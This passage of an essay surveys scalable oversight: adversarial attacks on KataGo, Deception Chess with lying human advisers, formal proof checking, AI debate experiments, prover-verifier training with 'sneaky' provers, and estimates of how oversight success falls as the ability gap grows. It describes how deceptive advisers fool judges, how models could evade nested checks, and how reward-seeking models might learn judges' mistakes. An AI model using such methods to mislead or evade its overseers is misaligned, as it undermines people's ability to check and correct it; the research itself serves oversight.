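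A strong program can also lose without having a flaw. In Fog of War chess, each player sees only the squares their own pieces can move to. *General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games* (Zhang and Sandholm, 2026) describes Obscuro, a program that beat the top-ranked human by 16 games to 4 but lost 3 of 100 games to weaker players. Even a perfect player would sometimes lose, because some guesses about hidden pieces will be wrong. In Go nothing is hidden, so KataGo's losses are evidence that it failed to learn something.

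KataGo's record against professionals is therefore good evidence that it will beat the next professional who plays normally, but poor evidence that it will beat someone who has looked for its weaknesses. Predicting the second result would require knowing how KataGo does against the opponent best able to beat it, which nobody can calculate for Go.

This weakens any argument that a superintelligence would be certain to defeat people simply because it is more capable on average. But the attackers had advantages that people might not have outside a game. They could play unlimited practice games against a copy of KataGo that didn't change, and losing had no consequences. A system that kept learning, or that people could oppose only once, would be much harder to exploit in this way. People would also have to find such a weakness before they could rely on it. KataGo had been public since 2019, and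 as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had used this weakness before their team found it.

### Advisers who want the player to lose

A chess engine may have blind spots, but it is designed to win. Miller and colleagues proposed an experiment in which, before a game, a player is randomly assigned a much stronger adviser who wants the player either to win or to lose. The player knows the odds of each but not which kind of adviser they have. The odds are bad enough that always ignoring the adviser would be better than always obeying it. The experiment would test whether the player can do better than either policy by judging each piece of advice.

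The deceptive adviser will lose the player's attention if it suggests obviously bad moves, but if it gives good advice to win trust, the player may reach a position good enough to win without help. It needs moves that look good to a human and fail several turns later. The honest adviser may also struggle to persuade the player, because a strong move may look wrong and a dishonest adviser can copy anything it says to prove its good faith. It may therefore have to recommend a weaker move that the player can understand.

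Miller and colleagues also show that a player with nothing to lose can have good reason to follow an adviser who is probably hostile. Suppose a prize is behind one of ten doors and only the adviser knows which. Without advice, the player has a 10% chance of picking the right door, so following the advice is better if there is more than a 10% chance that the adviser is honest. A player in a nearly lost chess position has a similar reason to follow advice.

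*Deception Chess* reports a small 2023 test of the idea, with people as the advisers. The player, Alex, was rated about 800 to 900. Three advisers, equivalent to roughly 1500 to 1600, discussed each move with Alex online, and two of them were secretly trying to make Alex lose. The opponent was a computer program estimated at 1200 to 1300. At those ratings, Alex would be expected to score about 9% playing alone.

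Alex won, but afterwards gave a 70% probability that Aphyer, a dishonest adviser, was the honest one. Aphyer had planned to give good advice until Alex trusted him and then betray that trust, but the program collapsed before he had the chance. He thought he could probably have ruined the game if it had lasted another 15 moves. The win is therefore weaker evidence of Alex's ability to resist deception than it first seems.

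On move 21, the honest adviser recommended an aggressive queen move. Aphyer also thought the move was best, so he invented a worry that the queen might be trapped. Alex believed him and played a quieter move. An engine later showed that the worry was justified and the quieter move was better. Near the end, the honest adviser recommended a pawn advance that would have led to a simple win, but everybody found it suspicious and Alex played something else.

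Alex mostly judged the moves rather than the advisers, and found it much easier to compare suggested moves than to think of good ones. This supports the hope that people can use advice they could not have produced. Alex avoided risky positions, however strongly the advisers recommended them. This gives some protection against deception but also rules out some of the best advice.

A second game had the opposite result. The player was new to chess and sometimes confused by the notation, and the three advisers were each rated about 1900. Short of time, the player followed a deceptive adviser and captured a rook, although the honest adviser insisted that this was a terrible blunder. The player lost their queen as a result, and soon lost the game. Afterwards, the player was sure that the adviser who had recommended the capture had lied, and identified the other deceptive adviser with 90% confidence.

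The player who misidentified the honest adviser won, and the one who identified both deceivers lost. Two games are too few to establish a pattern, and the second player may have become suspicious only after the disaster. But they show that spotting a liar and rejecting a bad move are different skills. The wider gap in ability also changed the discussion, because the advisers could explain little beyond the next move or two to a beginner. They argued from general principles instead, and false arguments of that kind are as easy to make as true ones.

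### Why games are favourable cases

Chess and Go have a fixed goal that everyone agrees on, so a grandmaster may doubt AlphaZero's judgment about a move but never has to ask whether it is pursuing a different goal. The rules also define every possible move. AlphaGo's 37th move surprised the commentators, but they knew it was legal and could start working out its purpose at once.

Players also learn quickly whether they were right. They can finish a game in an afternoon and use an engine to evaluate any move they didn't make. Shin and colleagues could score millions of decisions against the alternatives, and an engine could show whether Alex's queen would have been trapped. Nobody can check advice about a company merger against the alternatives in this way.

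Finally, a program can play millions of games before anyone relies on it. Tseng and colleagues chose Go partly because these advantages should make it easier to build a robust system there. On average, KataGo plays far better than people, its opponents can only place a stone or pass, and it trains entirely by playing against opponents that try to win.

People may therefore find it much harder to learn from advisers in other fields, or to catch their mistakes, than they have in chess and Go. The failure to repair KataGo is more likely to recur in other fields. It happened even though engineers knew exactly what was wrong, could produce as many examples as they liked and could measure each repair by playing more games. They will rarely have all three advantages with a system that gives advice about medicine or war.

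## How well weak judges check stronger AI systems

A chess player can test advice by playing on, but people can rarely test other advice this way, so those who could not have produced an answer need another way to check it. Trust based on verification assumes that checking an answer is easier than producing it. In mathematics the difference can be enormous, because a small program can check a proof that no person managed to find.

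The local smoothing conjecture is, roughly, that waves can stay very sharply focused only briefly. According to the Chinese news report *OpenAI公布数学、计算机和物理学3项新发现* (张, 2026), an OpenAI model proved it on 18 October 2026, and a version in the proof language Lean followed the next day.

A Lean proof starts from definitions, earlier theorems and a few axioms, which are assumed without proof. A small program called the kernel checks that each step follows from these by fixed rules, and rejects the whole proof if any step fails. The kernel contains no knowledge of the proof's subject, and it applies the same rules to a superintelligence's proof as to a student's. Kleppmann (2025) points out in *Prediction* that it doesn't matter if a language model invents nonsense, because the checker will reject the proof and the model will have to try again.

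Without such a checker, specialists have to do the checking. In February 2026, OpenAI published a model's attempts at the First Proof problems, a set of research questions in specialised fields of mathematics. It said their correctness was "hard to establish without expert review". After hearing from experts, it could say only that at least five had a high chance of being correct.

### Whether the formal statement says what people meant

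Lean guarantees that the proof establishes the formal statement, but people have to check that it is the statement they meant. Fermat's last theorem says that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers when n is greater than 2. Suppose someone types it into Lean and leaves out "positive". Then a = 0, b = 1 and c = 1 is a solution, and an AI system could return a valid disproof of the mistyped statement.

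A statement can also be true only because it applies to nothing. "Every even prime greater than 2 is a perfect square" is easy to prove because no such primes exist. Lean's conventions can also mislead a newcomer. In its natural numbers (0, 1, 2, ...), 3 − 5 and 1 ÷ 0 both equal 0.

A formal theorem may also cover less than the papers published with it. In December 2026, an OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture by constructing an "exotic" sphere, a space that matches the ordinary four-dimensional sphere continuously but not smoothly. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) explains that the Lean theorem establishes one such sphere, which is enough to refute the conjecture. Human readers still have to check the further claim, made in the six papers, that there are infinitely many. They also have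 to check the main paper's argument, because the Lean proof reaches the result by a different route.

Someone who wants to rely on the Lean result needs to check only its statement and the definitions the statement uses. According to GeekRadar, a public report shows that the proof uses only Lean's standard axioms and has no *admitted* steps, which are gaps an author has marked as unproved.

Formal statements are sometimes short. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released a large collection of results, with Lean versions of many of the proofs (*Sharing AI progress in mathematics*). One result restricts where the zeros of the Riemann zeta function can lie, which determines how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. The paper is 199 pages long, but its Lean statement takes only nine lines (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026, *On mass-produced math*). The statement also uses the definition of the zeta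 function from Lean's standard mathematical library, so there is little room for a trick.

Leech and colleagues counted 372 problems in the release, 42% of them with a complete Lean proof. Four days later, nobody had confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. Authors had already withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others, which Leech and colleagues consider normal at the frontier of mathematics.

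The people who posed a problem are often the best at comparing a formal statement of it with the original. When OpenAI's model disproved the exponential time hypothesis about hard search problems, Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi, who had proposed the hypothesis with Francis Zane, agreed to help lead a team to examine and explain the result. They and Ryan Williams, who joined them, wrote that nobody should treat their participation as a certification, because others needed to be able to reconstruct, question and build on the result.

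A correct proof may also leave mathematicians unsure why the result is true. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* calls its manuscripts "a form of raw research data" that still has to become scientific understanding. People need that understanding if they want to use the proof's ideas elsewhere, but not if they only want to know whether a conjecture is true.

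### Proofs about software

A tester can run a program on millions of random inputs, a method called *fuzzing*, and still miss an input that crashes it. A proof can cover every input of up to 64 megabytes, even though the number of such inputs has more than 150 million digits. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how its Claude model proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries.

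OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) describes how software automatically turned existing fuzz tests into formal statements, and Claude then proved that no input of up to 64 megabytes would make the program fail. The proofs are written in Rocq, a proof checker similar to Lean, and total about 180 million lines. Claude also found hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed and prepared fixes.

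The guarantee is precise but narrow. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that it covers 239 places where a test enters the code, in a mathematical model of one type of processor and operating system. Within those limits, the program will exit normally, but it could still return a wrong answer. For one compression routine in the Linux kernel, Claude also proved that the code follows the published standard.

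In *AlphaProof Code*, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026) prove broader properties of the code behind the messaging app Signal, including that the two parties can authenticate each other. Their AI agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of Lean proof. People still have to trust about 26,000 lines, which specify what "secure" means and how the processor carries out its instructions. At ten seconds a line, a person could read those lines in about 72 hours, while reading the proof would take about nine years of full-time work. Even so, 26,000 lines are a lot to read without missing a mistake.

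In *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude*, Succinct, a company that builds proof systems, reports that the definitions and statements were harder to produce than the proofs. Claude's definitions worked but were difficult to read, and the staff spent most of their time rewriting them so that a person could audit them. A proof doesn't need to be readable, because only the proof checker has to process it.

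People can also forget which parts of a product the proofs cover. In 2025, Succinct announced a project to verify all the core components of SP1 Hypercube, its system for proving that a program has run correctly. In *On Formal Verification and a Bug in SP1 Hypercube*, Gunton (2026) later clarified that the project had established strong security properties for certain parts of the system. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) conclude more generally that a checked proof verifies only its own model and specification. They have a financial interest in this claim because their company sells help with specifications, but the Signal and Succinct projects support it.

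For claims without a proof, even an easy check takes someone's time. Anthropic used another Claude model to look for security flaws in 281 open-source projects and found 23,019 candidates. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* reports that by May 2026 outside firms had reviewed 1,900 of these and confirmed 1,726, or about 91%. Nobody outside Anthropic had reviewed the other 21,119. If those were about as reliable, they would include roughly 1,900 unidentified false alarms.

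### Debates with a hidden passage

Most questions have no formal statement that a program could check. Debate between two AI systems is meant to help weak judges with such questions. Its theoretical guarantees assume perfect play, so researchers have tested it with real models and people.

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan et al., 2024) is the best-known early test. Debaters who had read a story argued for different answers to a question about it. The judges saw only the arguments and the debaters' quotations from the story, which a program checked against the text. Language models acting as judges were right 48% of the time when given only the question and 76% of the time when they also had a debate. For human judges, the figures were 60% and 88%. Making the debaters more persuasive made the judges more accurate, which suggests that the added persuasiveness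 helped the debaters arguing for the correct answer more than it helped their opponents.

However, these judges mostly lacked information, not ability. A person allowed to read the story could have answered without help, whereas an amateur who sees the whole chessboard still doesn't know why Deep Blue moved its queen. The checked quotations also gave the judges some facts they could be sure of, but an adviser who recommends an economic policy can't settle much by quoting a text.

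Kenton and colleagues (2024) separated gaps in information from gaps in ability in *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs*. Weaker models judged stronger ones on questions about passages that only the debaters could see, and on tasks such as mathematics, coding and logic, where the judge had the same information as the debaters. Debate beat *consultancy*, in which a single system argues for an answer that may be wrong, on every kind of task. Debate also beat having the judge answer alone when there was a hidden passage, but the results were mixed on the other tasks. Stronger debaters led to more accurate judges, though the effect was smaller than in earlier studies.

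### Debates with a gap in ability

More recent experiments help explain the mixed results. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) tested weaker judges on code and logic problems whose answers a program could check. One system proposed an answer and another criticised it. Debate helped only when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge treated the criticism as a set of claims to verify.

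In two pairings of models, debate had no effect. The critic was about as good as the judge, and the judge treated the critic's objections as testimony to summarise. These judges did far less checking of their own once a critic had spoken.

Further rounds of argument made no measurable difference to the judge, and a single independent criticism gave most of the benefit. In theory, though, the rounds are essential because they narrow the dispute. The debaters may not have narrowed their disputes effectively, or these problems may have been small enough to settle with one good objection.

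Judges of similar ability can respond to debate in opposite ways. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports that debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy as a judge from 84.85% to 90.40% but lowered Claude Sonnet 4's from 85.26% to 78.95%. The statistical evidence for either change is not strong (p = 0.044 and p = 0.068). Both judges were about 85% accurate before the debate, so most of their final score came from what they already knew. The paper therefore recommends recording what a judge believes before the debate.

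*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) tests an alternative to debate in which two systems that disagree work through their dispute step by step and try to reach a consensus for the judge to verify. For the weakest judges, this did better than debate by an average of 6.3%, but for two stronger groups of judges, it did worse by 3.7% and 2.8%. A plausible explanation is that strong judges learn from watching the systems argue, while weak judges can't follow the argument.

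The figures come from a single pair of systems, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4. Collaboration also removes a protection that debate provides. If both systems share a mistaken belief, or both gain from the same wrong answer, they can agree on it and present the judge with a calm, orderly argument for something false. Judges who benefit most from a consensus are the least able to notice such an error.

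### Training models to write checkable solutions

Another approach is to make the answers easier to judge without changing the judge. Kirchner and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, started from the finding that training a model only to get correct answers can make its solutions harder to follow. They trained a small model, the verifier, to predict whether solutions to school mathematics problems were correct. They also trained a larger model both as a "helpful" prover, which had to write correct solutions that the verifier would accept, and as a "sneaky" prover, which had to write wrong solutions that the verifier would accept.

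Over repeated rounds, the verifier became harder to fool and the helpful prover's solutions became more accurate. People who had little time to check each solution also judged the helpful prover's work more accurately as training went on, although the judge in training was a small model.

People also became worse at judging the sneaky prover's solutions. The same training therefore produces both clear explanations of right answers and convincing explanations of wrong ones, so the reader of a clear solution still has to know which kind of prover wrote it. In Lean, by contrast, a dishonest prover gains nothing from practice at fooling the kernel, as long as the kernel has no bugs.

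Adding a critic requires no further training. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* suggests first testing whether the critic outperforms the judge and whether the judge will check what it reads, then using one answer, one criticism and a judgment. The two methods could work together, since a critic can probably find mistakes more easily in a solution that is easy to follow.

### How success falls as the gap grows

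These experiments compare only a few judges with a few systems. In *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight*, Engels and colleagues (2025) tried to estimate how the success of oversight changes as the gap in ability between overseer and system grows. They treat oversight as a game between the two and give each player an Elo rating, as in chess. Once a player is capable enough to do the task at all, its rating rises with its general ability, up to a level where more ability no longer helps.

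They studied four games: debate, the party game Mafia, spotting a deliberately planted flaw in code, and a war game. They also examined *nested* oversight, in which a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then becomes trusted and checks the next. At a total gap of 400 points in general ability, their estimated success rates were:

| Game | Chance that oversight succeeds |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
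| Mafia | 13.5% |
| Planted flaws in code | 10.0% |
| War game | 9.4% |

A chess player rated 400 points below an opponent would score only about 9%. The overseer does much better in debate, which supports the idea that debate favors the truth. Oversight by debate still fails almost half the time, though, and all four success rates fall further when the systems being overseen are stronger.

Smaller steps help only up to a point, because every step has to succeed. Suppose an overseer has a 50% chance of successfully checking a system 400 points above it. If its chance follows the Elo formula, it rises to 76% for a gap of 200 points and 85% for a gap of 100. Two steps of 200 points then both succeed 58% of the time (0.76 × 0.76), but four steps of 100 points all succeed only 52% of the time. This assumes that failures are independent. If a model that evades a check then helps its successors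 evade theirs, the later checks are less reliable.

Such forecasts are also risky because they rely on ratings, which didn't predict KataGo's losses to programs that amateurs can beat. A system that has found a particular judge's weakness could likewise do far better than its rating suggests. The estimates are more useful as evidence that oversight doesn't automatically keep up with ability than as odds of successful oversight for any real system.

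### When the judge is wrong and the system is right

All these experiments count an answer as wrong if it differs from the researchers' own. As AI systems improve, the researchers' answers become a less reliable standard.

*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) contains 50 unpublished calculations collected from specialists in theoretical physics. A world expert could solve a typical one in about a day or less, and other physicists would need much longer. The best AI agent, GPT-6 Astra, gave the right final answer to 49 of them, for under three dollars each on average.

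The agent's score looked lower at first because Chandra and colleagues marked several more of its answers wrong. They then went back to the specialists who had supplied the problems. In each case, the specialists found a subtle error in their own solution and, after correcting it, agreed with the agent.

The specialists recognised their mistakes when something prompted them to look, which supports the view that checking is easier than doing. But they were not weak judges, since they had invented the problems and knew the techniques. A judge without that knowledge would have seen only that a machine disagreed with an expert, and would probably have sided with the expert.

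Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, found that such errors are common. They examined questions from four physics tests on which graders had marked every one of the model GPT-5.6 Sol's attempts as wrong. Physicists then worked out who was at fault:

| Source of the error | Questions |
|---|---|
| Faulty question or answer key | 143 |
| Grader rejected a correct answer | 95 |
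| The model | 12 |

Some of the causes were trivial. One automatic grader gave no credit for P/(3√6) because the answer key had the equivalent √6P/18. Others took an expert to recognize. One question, from a further test, asked for an energy without specifying which of two standard conventions to use, and the two answers differ by a factor of four.

The model's real mistakes were often subtle. In one problem, a projectile explodes in flight and its fragments can land at different times. All four attempts applied a correct principle about the fragments' centre of mass to their landing places, but the principle only covers their positions at a single moment. Someone who knew the principle but had not thought about the timing would have accepted the argument.

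As a system gets better, its disagreement with an answer key becomes weaker evidence that the system is wrong. Suppose the key is wrong on 5% of questions, the system is wrong on 2%, and the errors are independent. Then only the key is wrong on 0.05 × 0.98, or 4.9%, of questions, and only the system is wrong on 0.95 × 0.02, or 1.9%. When exactly one of them is wrong, it is the key 72% of the time.

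People would be wrong to defer to a system every time they disagree with it. Without internet access, GPT-6 Astra wrongly dismissed two of the physics problems as unsolvable. The specialists settled their disagreements by redoing the calculation, which is the right response when someone can do it.

A disagreement between the key and the system prompts a second look, but nobody has a reason to investigate when both make the same mistake or when a wrong argument happens to end in the right number. Ansari and colleagues chose the questions in those four tests because graders had rejected the answers, so they could not have found wrong answers that graders had accepted. *PHYRD* (2026), another physics test, warns that agreement on a number doesn't show that the argument behind it is valid. This is a drawback of grading only final answers, as Chandra and colleagues did.

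Faulty judgments do more damage in training than in a test. Ansari and colleagues point out that a model trained to match a flawed answer key may learn to give its wrong answers. A reward-seeking model would have an especially strong incentive to learn its judges' mistakes, because it gets more reward for repeating them than for being right.

### From answer keys to long-term advice

In each of these settings, somebody could eventually find out which answers were right:

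| Setting | What the judge lacked | What settled the question |
|---|---|---|
| Lean and Rocq proofs | The ability to find the proof | The checker, for the formal statement |
| Khan and colleagues | The story | The story |
| Kenton and colleagues | A passage in some tasks, ability in others | An answer key |
| Kirchner and colleagues | Time, for the human judges | An answer key |
| Code and logic debates (2026) | Ability | A program that checked the answer |
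| Engels and colleagues | Ability | The rules of each game |
| Chandra and colleagues | Very little | The specialists' corrected solutions |

The gap in ability is widest in the first row, where the checker does something no human judge could do at that length. In the debate experiments with a real gap, the judges were usually AI models and researchers could already solve the problems, so the results show how a weaker model judges a stronger one on known problems. Judging a system on questions that nobody can solve goes a step further, and so far the evidence that people could do it comes mostly from formal proof.

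Suppose an AI system advises a government on where to build a dam that should last fifty years. Engineers can recalculate the load on the wall and check the plan's quotations against the geological survey. A proof checker can confirm that the gate software never opens every gate at once. A critic might notice that the plan ignores an old landslide, which people could then look for. These checks would catch many bad plans, and most of the checks would work even if the system were far more capable than the engineers.

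The plan also depends on how rainfall and the population downstream will change, and on how much weight to give a village that would have to move. Nobody can check the rainfall and population forecasts for decades, and there is nothing to check the village's weight against. People can check that the system used its assumptions consistently, but if one of them was badly chosen, the dam will still be a bad one.

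Physicists have run into a small version of this problem. Chandra and colleagues observe that when they ask agents to propose new research problems, the agents tend to concentrate on details that a person might find uninteresting. They call this a difference in "taste" and say they can't measure it. They may well be right that the agents' taste is poor. But when they disagreed with an agent about a calculation, they could ask the specialists to work through it again, and they can't settle a disagreement about which problem deserves ten years of work that way.

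The conditions for a useful critic are just as hard to establish. To find out whether a critic is better than the judge, researchers need questions whose answers they know. They could ask about old decisions, such as which dams from the 1970s would fail. But a model that has read about the failures may remember them instead of predicting them. A fair test would need a model trained only on what people knew at the time, or old cases missing from the model's training data. Even this test would measure the critic's judgment only about dams that people designed, and a more capable system might propose a kind of dam that nobody has built.
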